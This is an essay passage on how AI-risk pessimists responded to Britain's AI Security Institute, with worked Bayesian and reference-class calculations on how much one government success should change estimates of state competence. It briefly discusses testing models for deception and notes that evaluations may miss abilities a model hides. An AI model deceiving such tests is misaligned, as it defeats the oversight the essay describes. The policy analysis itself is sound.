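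SammyDMartin also argued that the pessimists had misread why governments were doing nothing about AI. By 2021 it was obvious to specialists how much AI would change the world, so they took this inaction to mean that governments were incapable. SammyDMartin thought decision-makers had simply not understood the evidence and would act once they did, though not necessarily well.

This is a plausible account of why ministers ignored AI until 2023. It is a weaker answer to Soares, because his main example was research that might start a pandemic. By 2021 ministers already knew that pandemics were bad, although some may have doubted that a laboratory could cause one.

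Even the commenter SammyDMartin had not changed sides, having argued since 2020 that people underrate how strongly societies respond to a crisis. SammyDMartin ranked the year's progress on AI governance at about the 60th percentile of their own expectations, and guessed that it was at the 98th percentile of some other people's.

The institute's later work partly bears out these hopes. It has tested whether models deceive people, and its directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026 showed no sign of false reassurance. But Oliver Habryka, whose doubts Barnett was answering, had made the narrower prediction that governments would not adopt any testing system that would hold up against a model trying to deceive it. Nobody has shown that the British institute has such a system. Barnett gave a 60% to 90% probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception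 before 2035. That forecast remains unresolved, because American developers still submit their models for testing voluntarily.

Other readers doubted that a few good weeks proved much. Harrison Durland agreed that pessimists such as Soares should update, but he wanted to know how often this kind of political talk leads to action. He feared that governments would delay or weaken their plans, then move on to the next crisis.

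Ulrik Horn raised a different problem, that effective altruists had paid for much of the work on AI policy. A ranking of AI think tanks placed two organisations from their circle, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, above the much older Chatham House. If politicians were acting because of the policy work, their response is weaker evidence of how governments behave without outside help. Another commenter distrusted the ranking but agreed that years of groundwork had made it easier for scientists such as Bengio and Hinton to speak out. Barnett's and Horn's explanations are compatible, since ChatGPT could have led ministers to seek advice that effective altruists had already prepared.

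### What moved Zvi Mowshowitz and MIRI

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentaries on AI, came closer to saying that a government had surprised him. In Mowshowitz (2023), *On the UK Summit*, he wrote that the Taskforce seemed to be building a very strong team despite government salaries and rules. He also wrote that he would have been thrilled to hear six months earlier that governments would get as far as the summit declaration. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected.

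Mowshowitz put some of this down to luck. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that any restrictions on open-source AI should have to pass a high bar. Mowshowitz noted that Britain was led by Sunak instead of Dowden for reasons unrelated to AI, and that Britain could easily have been unhelpful. Neither Biden's order nor the summit had any force without further action. He wrote that in five years people might see the summit as a turning point or as a day when nothing important happened, and that neither would surprise him.

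MIRI changed its strategy more than anyone. Its researchers had spent two decades mostly on technical work, and Soares and Yudkowsky had made some of the strongest arguments for pessimism. At the start of 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in MIRI's strategy update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

The first was about technical research. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and some of them thought less time was left because they had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected.

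The second was that people had listened. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a private forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone to estimate the probability that AI would lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the beginning of the year.

He did not mention the British institute or claim that governments had become more competent. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) qualified its new hope for an international agreement with "relatively speaking". MIRI had therefore raised its estimate that governments would listen and lowered its estimate of the alternative's chances. Either change could have justified the new strategy without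 any new confidence in civil servants. A commenter who defended the update wrote that without the premise that alignment would take too long, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

In a footnote to the update, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the emphasis. She argued that MIRI should do more technical work to support safety standards, and should present evidence to scientific advisers and regulators instead of making philosophical arguments to the public. She did not expect much regulation within three years. Of everyone involved, she came closest to the British institute's approach, but she too was arguing about what MIRI did best.

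Another reader objected to the move away from research. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

Approval from people who already worked on policy doesn't show a change of mind either. In 2025, for example, Ritchie and colleagues described Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, but they were writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

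### "They were right about what matters"

Some pessimists could accept all the praise for the institute and still see little reason to change their minds, because it cannot make a company do anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who had answered Soares, made the most informed version of this argument in April 2024, after leaving OpenAI, in a comment on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024).

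Kokotajlo wrote that policy discussion had settled on testing models and fixing the problems found. He feared that regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, could lead to a "selective pause" that left out the large companies that most needed to pause. He had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He would have been happy with a general pause but did not expect one, because "the corporations are too powerful".

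There is also a technical reason to doubt that testing can ensure safety. In *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, the AI safety company Conjecture advised that testers can never know how many of a model's abilities they have missed. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but passing doesn't show that it is safe. Conjecture recommended testing models at intervals during training and continuing only after they passed, but the institute can't require this.

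In a comment on Barnett's essay, Greg Colbourn complained that ministers had excluded a moratorium from discussion at Bletchley. He thought people were accepting a risk of catastrophe from AI at least 1,000 times higher than they would accept from nuclear power. Mowshowitz, who called Soares "the world's toughest crowd", reported that Soares thought the safety practices Britain had asked companies to adopt were mostly good but obviously not enough.

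Barnett answered this too, arguing that whether today's rules are strict enough matters less than whether governments can tighten them as evidence accumulates. On this view, a testing institute is valuable before any law exists, because ministers can use its evidence to judge when they need one. MIRI's update made a similar allowance. If governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also preferred a strong international ban but looked for indirect ways in which light rules might reduce the danger.

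The British record supports only half of that answer, since the institute has produced the evidence but no law on frontier AI has followed.

Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was fairly modest. He wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, and to publish and justify their reasons for expecting those systems to behave as intended. In November 2026 the institute's directors raised the problem of powerful internal models in their own letter to Burnham. By then, government experts and a critic of the government agreed about a central weakness of testing.

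### "A capable state may want the wrong thing"

The remaining group worries that governments will be good at pursuing bad aims. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn set out this fear by early July 2023, before the institute existed, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories about regulation. Three of them involve a regulator or licensing system that somebody created to make AI safe:

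- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to spend her time fixing its slightly poorer recognition of tattooed faces, because outdated rules require it.
- Officials refuse computing power for a harmless safety experiment while approving huge requests from large companies and arms manufacturers, which know how to fill in the forms.
- Lawmakers ban powerful models without a licence, which kills off open-source AI and gives a few companies a monopoly.

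In the other story, the United States bans its own AI industry, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.

1a3orn did not expect all of this. 1a3orn argued that coalitions with incompatible goals create agencies, so nobody should expect an agency to pursue the purpose its founders announced. One of 1a3orn's characters says that an agency has procedures rather than goals. The real-world examples were the ethics boards that review medical research and an American environmental law whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but leave out many similar renewable ones.

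*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a LessWrong post from about the same time, predicted that companies would avoid having to recertify a new and more dangerous model by presenting it as a slight improvement on an old one, as Boeing had done with the 737 MAX.

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in the discussion of his own post that companies are better than governments at taking the future into account. He reasoned that a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausted land would sell for less, but a politician near the end of a term has no such asset to sell. The commenter cousin_it replied that if politicians cared only about themselves, democracy would be pointless, because they would all obey the highest bidder.

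Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, added that strong regulation might lead to catastrophe, either because it could make totalitarian rule possible or because governments might be worse at alignment than companies. He thought the chance of this was high enough that people who put the risk of doom at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. Kokotajlo answered that surgeons operate on dying patients even though surgery often goes wrong. Wei Dai, who had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought that advanced AI would make it more likely, and supported a pause partly for that reason. Another commenter asked how having no regulation would keep governments from working on AI, since the leading companies had already attracted their attention.

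A participant called Orpheus16 questioned where the suspicion came from, and wrote that strong cultural pressure had discouraged people in the field from talking to policymakers. Orpheus16 added that if the field had attracted national security officials instead of Bay Area libertarians, its members might have found it equally ridiculous to let companies decide how advanced AI should develop.

Most of 1a3orn's stories depend on a regulator with power over companies, and the British institute is not one. It has also paid for research that a box-ticking agency would probably avoid. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the institute's fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, with an agenda that includes game theory and cognitive science. The post describes the agenda as surprisingly theoretical and the sum as modest, presumably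 less than the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety each year. Still, a government was paying for work that this community had long wanted.

The American institute gives the worry more support, since its priorities moved towards trade and rivalry with China under Trump. Not everyone saw its renaming in 2025 as a change of purpose. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was a fair reading of the task list at the time, but the institute stopped publishing its assessments about a year later.

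Mowshowitz now treats the British and American governments very differently. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026), he used new results from the British institute's tests of Mythos as evidence against the White House's refusal to let Anthropic give more people access to the model. In 2023, he had wondered whether the institute's predecessor, the Taskforce, could produce anything tangible enough to keep its political support.

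## How much should one success shift an estimate of government competence?

Mowshowitz and Soares could agree on everything the British institute did and still disagree about how far it should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the rationalists' talk of priors and updates, helps explain how, because the same success can be strong evidence for one claim about governments and almost no evidence for another. The probabilities and ratios in the calculations here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

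### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In the odds form of the rule, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* explains, updating takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. *Introduction to Bayes Rule Odds Form*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, calls adjusting an estimate by this ratio a "Bayesian update".

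Suppose that in early 2023 someone thought there was a 20% chance that a government can build a skilled AI unit within a year (the hiring claim). They then see the British institute's first-year record. Suppose such a record had a 50% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

- Old odds: 1 to 4
- Likelihood ratio: 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10
- New odds: 10 to 4
- New probability: 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%

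The 50% allows for the possibility that governments can do this but Britain happened to fail. One skilled unit proves that a government can build one, so the 5% covers the chance that outsiders were misled about Britain, for example because the staff were less expert than Hogarth's totals suggested.

Suppose the same person also gives a 20% chance to the claim that a government can impose binding limits on a leading AI company. They might put the chance of seeing the British record at 50% if this claim is true and 40% if it is false. The ratio of 1.25 changes the odds from 1:4 to 1.25:4, which raises the estimate to only about 24%.

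The two probabilities are close because a government with no power over companies can still hire researchers and test whatever companies choose to share. It might even prefer that to regulating them. Someone persuaded by this could swap the two probabilities, which would lower the estimate from 20% to 17%. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter in the textbook Integrated Inferences, distinguishes how consistent evidence is with a hypothesis from how unique it is to it. The institute's first year is consistent with both claims but nearly unique only to the hiring claim.

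The starting point matters too. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes’ rule* warns that even fairly strong evidence need not make an unlikely claim very probable.

| Starting estimate | Hiring claim after the update (ratio 10) | Binding claim after the update (ratio 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 24% |
| 50% | 91% | 56% |

The ratio also depends on how unlikely a pessimist's theory made a success. Yudkowsky wrote that competence at the Bank of Japan would have been no surprise. Someone with the same attitude to AI institutes might have given a British success a 30% chance even if governments usually fail at such things. Their ratio for the hiring claim would be about 1.7, and their estimate would rise from 20% to 29%, so the institute would have taught them little. The person who told Hogarth that he would probably never recruit someone like Irving should raise their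 estimate more.

### The problem of picking a winner

These calculations treat Britain as the only government that tried. Other governments have set up similar bodies, so the share of such attempts that succeed is also relevant.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. A person whose belief is Beta(1,9) reasons roughly as if they had already seen one success and nine failures, so their average estimate of the success rate is 10%. Each new success adds one to the first parameter, and each new failure adds one to the second.

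- If Britain is the only attempt and it succeeds, the belief becomes Beta(2,9), and the average rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%.
- If Britain succeeds and nine comparable attempts fail, the belief becomes Beta(2,18), and the average is 2 ÷ 20, which is still 10%.

In the case with ten attempts, the record matches what the person expected, so they become more confident in the 10% without changing it. Someone who hears only about Britain will raise their estimate to 18%. This mistake is easy to make because successes are more interesting than failures. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, argues that people who read a lot of news collect examples that are mostly true but less and less representative. Journalists are more likely to write about an institute that tests unreleased models than about one that never finds a chief scientist.

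A single case shifts a weaker prior further. Beta(0.1,0.9) also has an average of 10%, but it represents a tenth as much experience, so one success raises its average to 55%. If nine other attempts then fail, the average falls back to 10%. Counting the failures is therefore more important when the prior is weak.

Scott Alexander made a general case for small updates in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. He imagined someone undecided between two theories, one putting the chance of a lab-leak pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. If COVID-19 turned out to have started with a lab leak, this person should raise the probability of the 33% theory to 76%. But their estimate for the next decade should rise only from 21% to 27.5%, because they already thought a leak was quite possible.

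His two theories can also describe governments, with either 33% or 10% of attempts to build a skilled AI unit succeeding. If the first government to try succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 3.3 in favour of the higher rate. If ten governments try, the probability of at least one success is 98% at the higher rate and 65% at the lower, a ratio of only 1.5. Learning that some government built a good institute is therefore much weaker evidence for the higher rate than learning that the first government to try built one.

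Britain was at or near the front of the field, and a pessimist could have named its taskforce as a test in April 2023, before anyone knew the result. That person could justifiably have made the full update from 10% to 18%, but would then have had to count the other attempts too. Bayes' rule gives the same final estimate in whatever order the evidence arrives.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help, but it is difficult to judge how many have succeeded. Calling them all failures would be unfair, since the American and Singaporean institutes have both tested frontier models. If the standard is strict enough that only Britain passes out of ten, the average stays at 10%. If it is loose enough that three pass, the belief becomes Beta(4,16), with an average of 20%. That 10-point change is bigger than the 8 points that Britain's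 success alone added.

The Beta calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not. A government that copies a British design and receives British help has a better chance than one starting from nothing, so its success is weaker evidence of what governments can do unaided. If a copy fails because its government gave it a tenth of the money, the failure mostly shows the effect of the budget. If nine failed copies held only as much information as three independent failures, the belief would become Beta(2,12), with an average of 14%.

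Britain's example may also have changed the success rate itself. Alexander thought dramatic events matter less as evidence than as occasions for people to act together, because each person can see that others are ready to act. The Bletchley summit was probably a similar occasion for governments considering their own institutes.

### When one case can carry weight

Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that whether researchers can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how they chose it, whereas many social scientists hold that they never can. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, so one government that hires a leading AI researcher refutes the claim that no government can. But few pessimists would defend a claim that absolute, and the claim that governments usually fail at hiring is consistent with many exceptions.

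Researchers learn more from a single case when they choose one that should be unusually easy or unusually hard. Flyvbjerg described a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It looked for a workplace that met every safety rule, because damage there would mean damage was likely at less careful firms. Soares used a ban on gain-of-function research as an easy case.

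Britain was an easy case in some ways because it had advantages such as Google DeepMind. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about countries without those advantages, though a failure would have been a bad sign for everyone else. Britain was a hard case on pay, since AI companies offered far more. The American institute's survival under Trump is stronger evidence that such bodies can outlast a change of government.

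Researchers can misjudge which kind of case they have. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if politics defeated the planners in Aalborg, it would probably defeat them anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than its equivalents elsewhere, so he had accidentally picked an extreme case.

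Political scientists also use process tracing to learn from a single case, testing rival explanations of an event against detailed evidence about how it happened. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, showed how to do this with explicit probabilities. They advised researchers to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals instead of with the claim that it is false, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways.

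Their main example is a 2005 reform in which Chile abolished a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Officials told her that the government had considered abolishing it in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under her explanation than under a rival explanation that credited Chile's cooperative party system, which had not changed since those earlier reforms. They judged it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

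They expressed these ratios in decibels. Each factor of ten adds 10 decibels, so a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, which they suggested as a threshold for decisive evidence. The British record gives 10 decibels for the hiring claim, which is substantial but not decisive. For the binding claim it gives about 1 decibel, roughly the smallest change in belief that people can reliably put a number on.

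The same method helps with the institute. Three explanations of its success are that the British state is generally good at building skilled units, that it can build them when a prime minister clears the way, and that it hired experts whom others had trained. Irving's arrival fits all three, so it does little to distinguish them. Westgarth's account of the months that officials spent questioning the OpenBind project is more useful. Such questioning would be surprising if the state were generally good at building skilled units, but not if it needed a prime minister to clear the way. If we put its probability at 20% in the first case and 80% in the second, the evidence favours the second explanation over the first by 4 to 1.

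Fairfield and Charman also advised treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said something. For example, Hogarth reported that his team had a total of 150 years of research experience, but he might have reported a similar figure for a weaker team. If the chances of such a report are 90% for a strong team and 60% for a weak one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Irving's hiring is harder to exaggerate and might deserve a ratio of 10.

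Simply multiplying such ratios together would count some of the evidence twice. If Leung's recruitment also had a ratio of 10 by itself, multiplying the two would give 100 and raise a 20% estimate to 96%. But once one respected researcher has joined, the next is easier to persuade, even if governments are generally bad at hiring. If the second recruitment therefore has a ratio of only 2, the combined ratio is 20 and the estimate rises to 83%. Treating the whole first year as one piece of evidence avoids much of this double counting.

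Predicting the next attempt calls for a different method, reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster looks at how similar past projects turned out before considering the details of the new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recommends this "outside view" to correct planners' habit of underestimating difficulties. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises departing from the record of past projects only on strong evidence that the new one is better or worse.

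The dispute about governments and AI is over which projects are similar. An optimist can choose special British units such as the Vaccine Taskforce and the Government Digital Service, while a pessimist can choose international bans, as Soares did. A forecast for a new national institute should probably start with the existing ones, although few of them are more than three years old. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that choosing the reference class involves "both art and science", and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent.

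Refusing to choose any reference class is worse. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes uniqueness bias, the tendency of managers to think their project is more unusual than it is, and reports that managers with this bias perform significantly worse. Pessimists risk the same error if they dismiss the institute as a fluke of Sunak's premiership, as do optimists if they think AI is too alarming for governments to handle in their usual way.

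### Are these numbers falsely precise?

Fairfield and Charman themselves objected to their method, Bayesian process tracing, on the grounds that social scientists have no agreed procedure for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, and that replacing words with numbers may hide vagueness behind "false precision". Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, went further and concluded that the method currently introduces more bias than it removes. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defended the method and disputed her account of it.

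The objection is right about the 71%. If the chance of seeing the British record when the hiring claim is false were 20% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 20% to only 38%. If that chance were 1%, the estimate would rise to 93%. No one can say which chance is correct, so the second digit of "71%" is meaningless.

The comparison between the claims is more robust. For the binding claim, changing the 40% to 30% gives an estimate of 29%, and changing it to 50% gives 20%. Even the lowest of these estimates for hiring is higher than the highest for binding. To reverse the order, a reader would have to argue that a government unable to hire experts would have produced a record like Britain's almost as often as a capable one.

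Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. Someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 50% will end far apart on the hiring claim, even if both accept a ratio of 10. Their dispute is about how governments behaved before 2023, and more facts about the institute will not settle it quickly. Fairfield and Charman suggested publishing the ratios in such cases and letting readers supply their own priors. They also acknowledged that a writer can explain the reasoning clearly without numbers. Their worked analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the article in which Fairfield first published that case and three others.

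### A separate update for each claim

The table applies the method to each claim that makes up the incompetence prior, treating speed in building institutions and speed in passing laws separately. Each row starts with an 80% belief in the pessimistic claim. The ratio is the probability of the British record if that claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true, so a ratio below 1 supports the pessimists.

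| Pessimistic claim | Main British evidence | Direction and size of update | Illustrative ratio | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot hire or understand technical experts | Irving, Leung and a technical staff of over 100 | Large fall | 10 | 29% |
| They are too slow to build institutions | Half a year from the first announcement to the institute's launch | Moderate fall | 3 | 57% |
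| They are too slow to pass laws | No frontier AI bill more than two years after Labour promised one | Small rise | 0.7 | 85% |
| They aim at the wrong target | A move from "sovereign" AI to tests for weapons, deception and loss of control | Small fall | 2 | 67% |
| They cannot bind powerful companies | Access that depends on companies' consent | Almost none | 1.25 | 76% |
| They do not learn from disasters | An institute founded before any AI disaster | None | 1 | 80% |

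The row on targets is the most debatable. A reader who cares mainly about bias and discrimination might think the institute's narrower remit moved it towards the wrong target, and so put the ratio below 1.

Washington's export controls on Anthropic are better evidence that a government can bind a company, but the quality of the British institute did not contribute to them.

The founding of the institute doesn't test whether governments learn from disasters, because ministers were responding to ChatGPT and to warnings. The security incidents of 2026 come closer to a test, since they preceded both the extra £120 million and Burnham's new committee. But even governments that learn little often respond to bad news with money and a committee, so the likelihood ratio for these responses would be only slightly above 1.

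If the British success justifies only a small update, so does COVID-19, which is also one case. Suppose the chance that governments would fail to ban gain-of-function research after the pandemic was 90% if they do not learn from disasters, and 50% if they sometimes do. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which would raise someone's confidence in the pessimists' view from 50% to 64%. Alexander described effective altruists overreacting to single cases. They were told to call out deceptive executives quickly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of their major donors, and then not to accuse an executive without conclusive proof after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman.

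Averaging the rows into one score for "government competence" would hide the differences that matter most when choosing a strategy. A plan to reduce AI risk may need both officials who can detect a dangerous model and a government that can stop its release. Under the illustrative figures of 71% for hiring and 24% for binding, such a plan has at most a 24% chance of working, however good the testers are.
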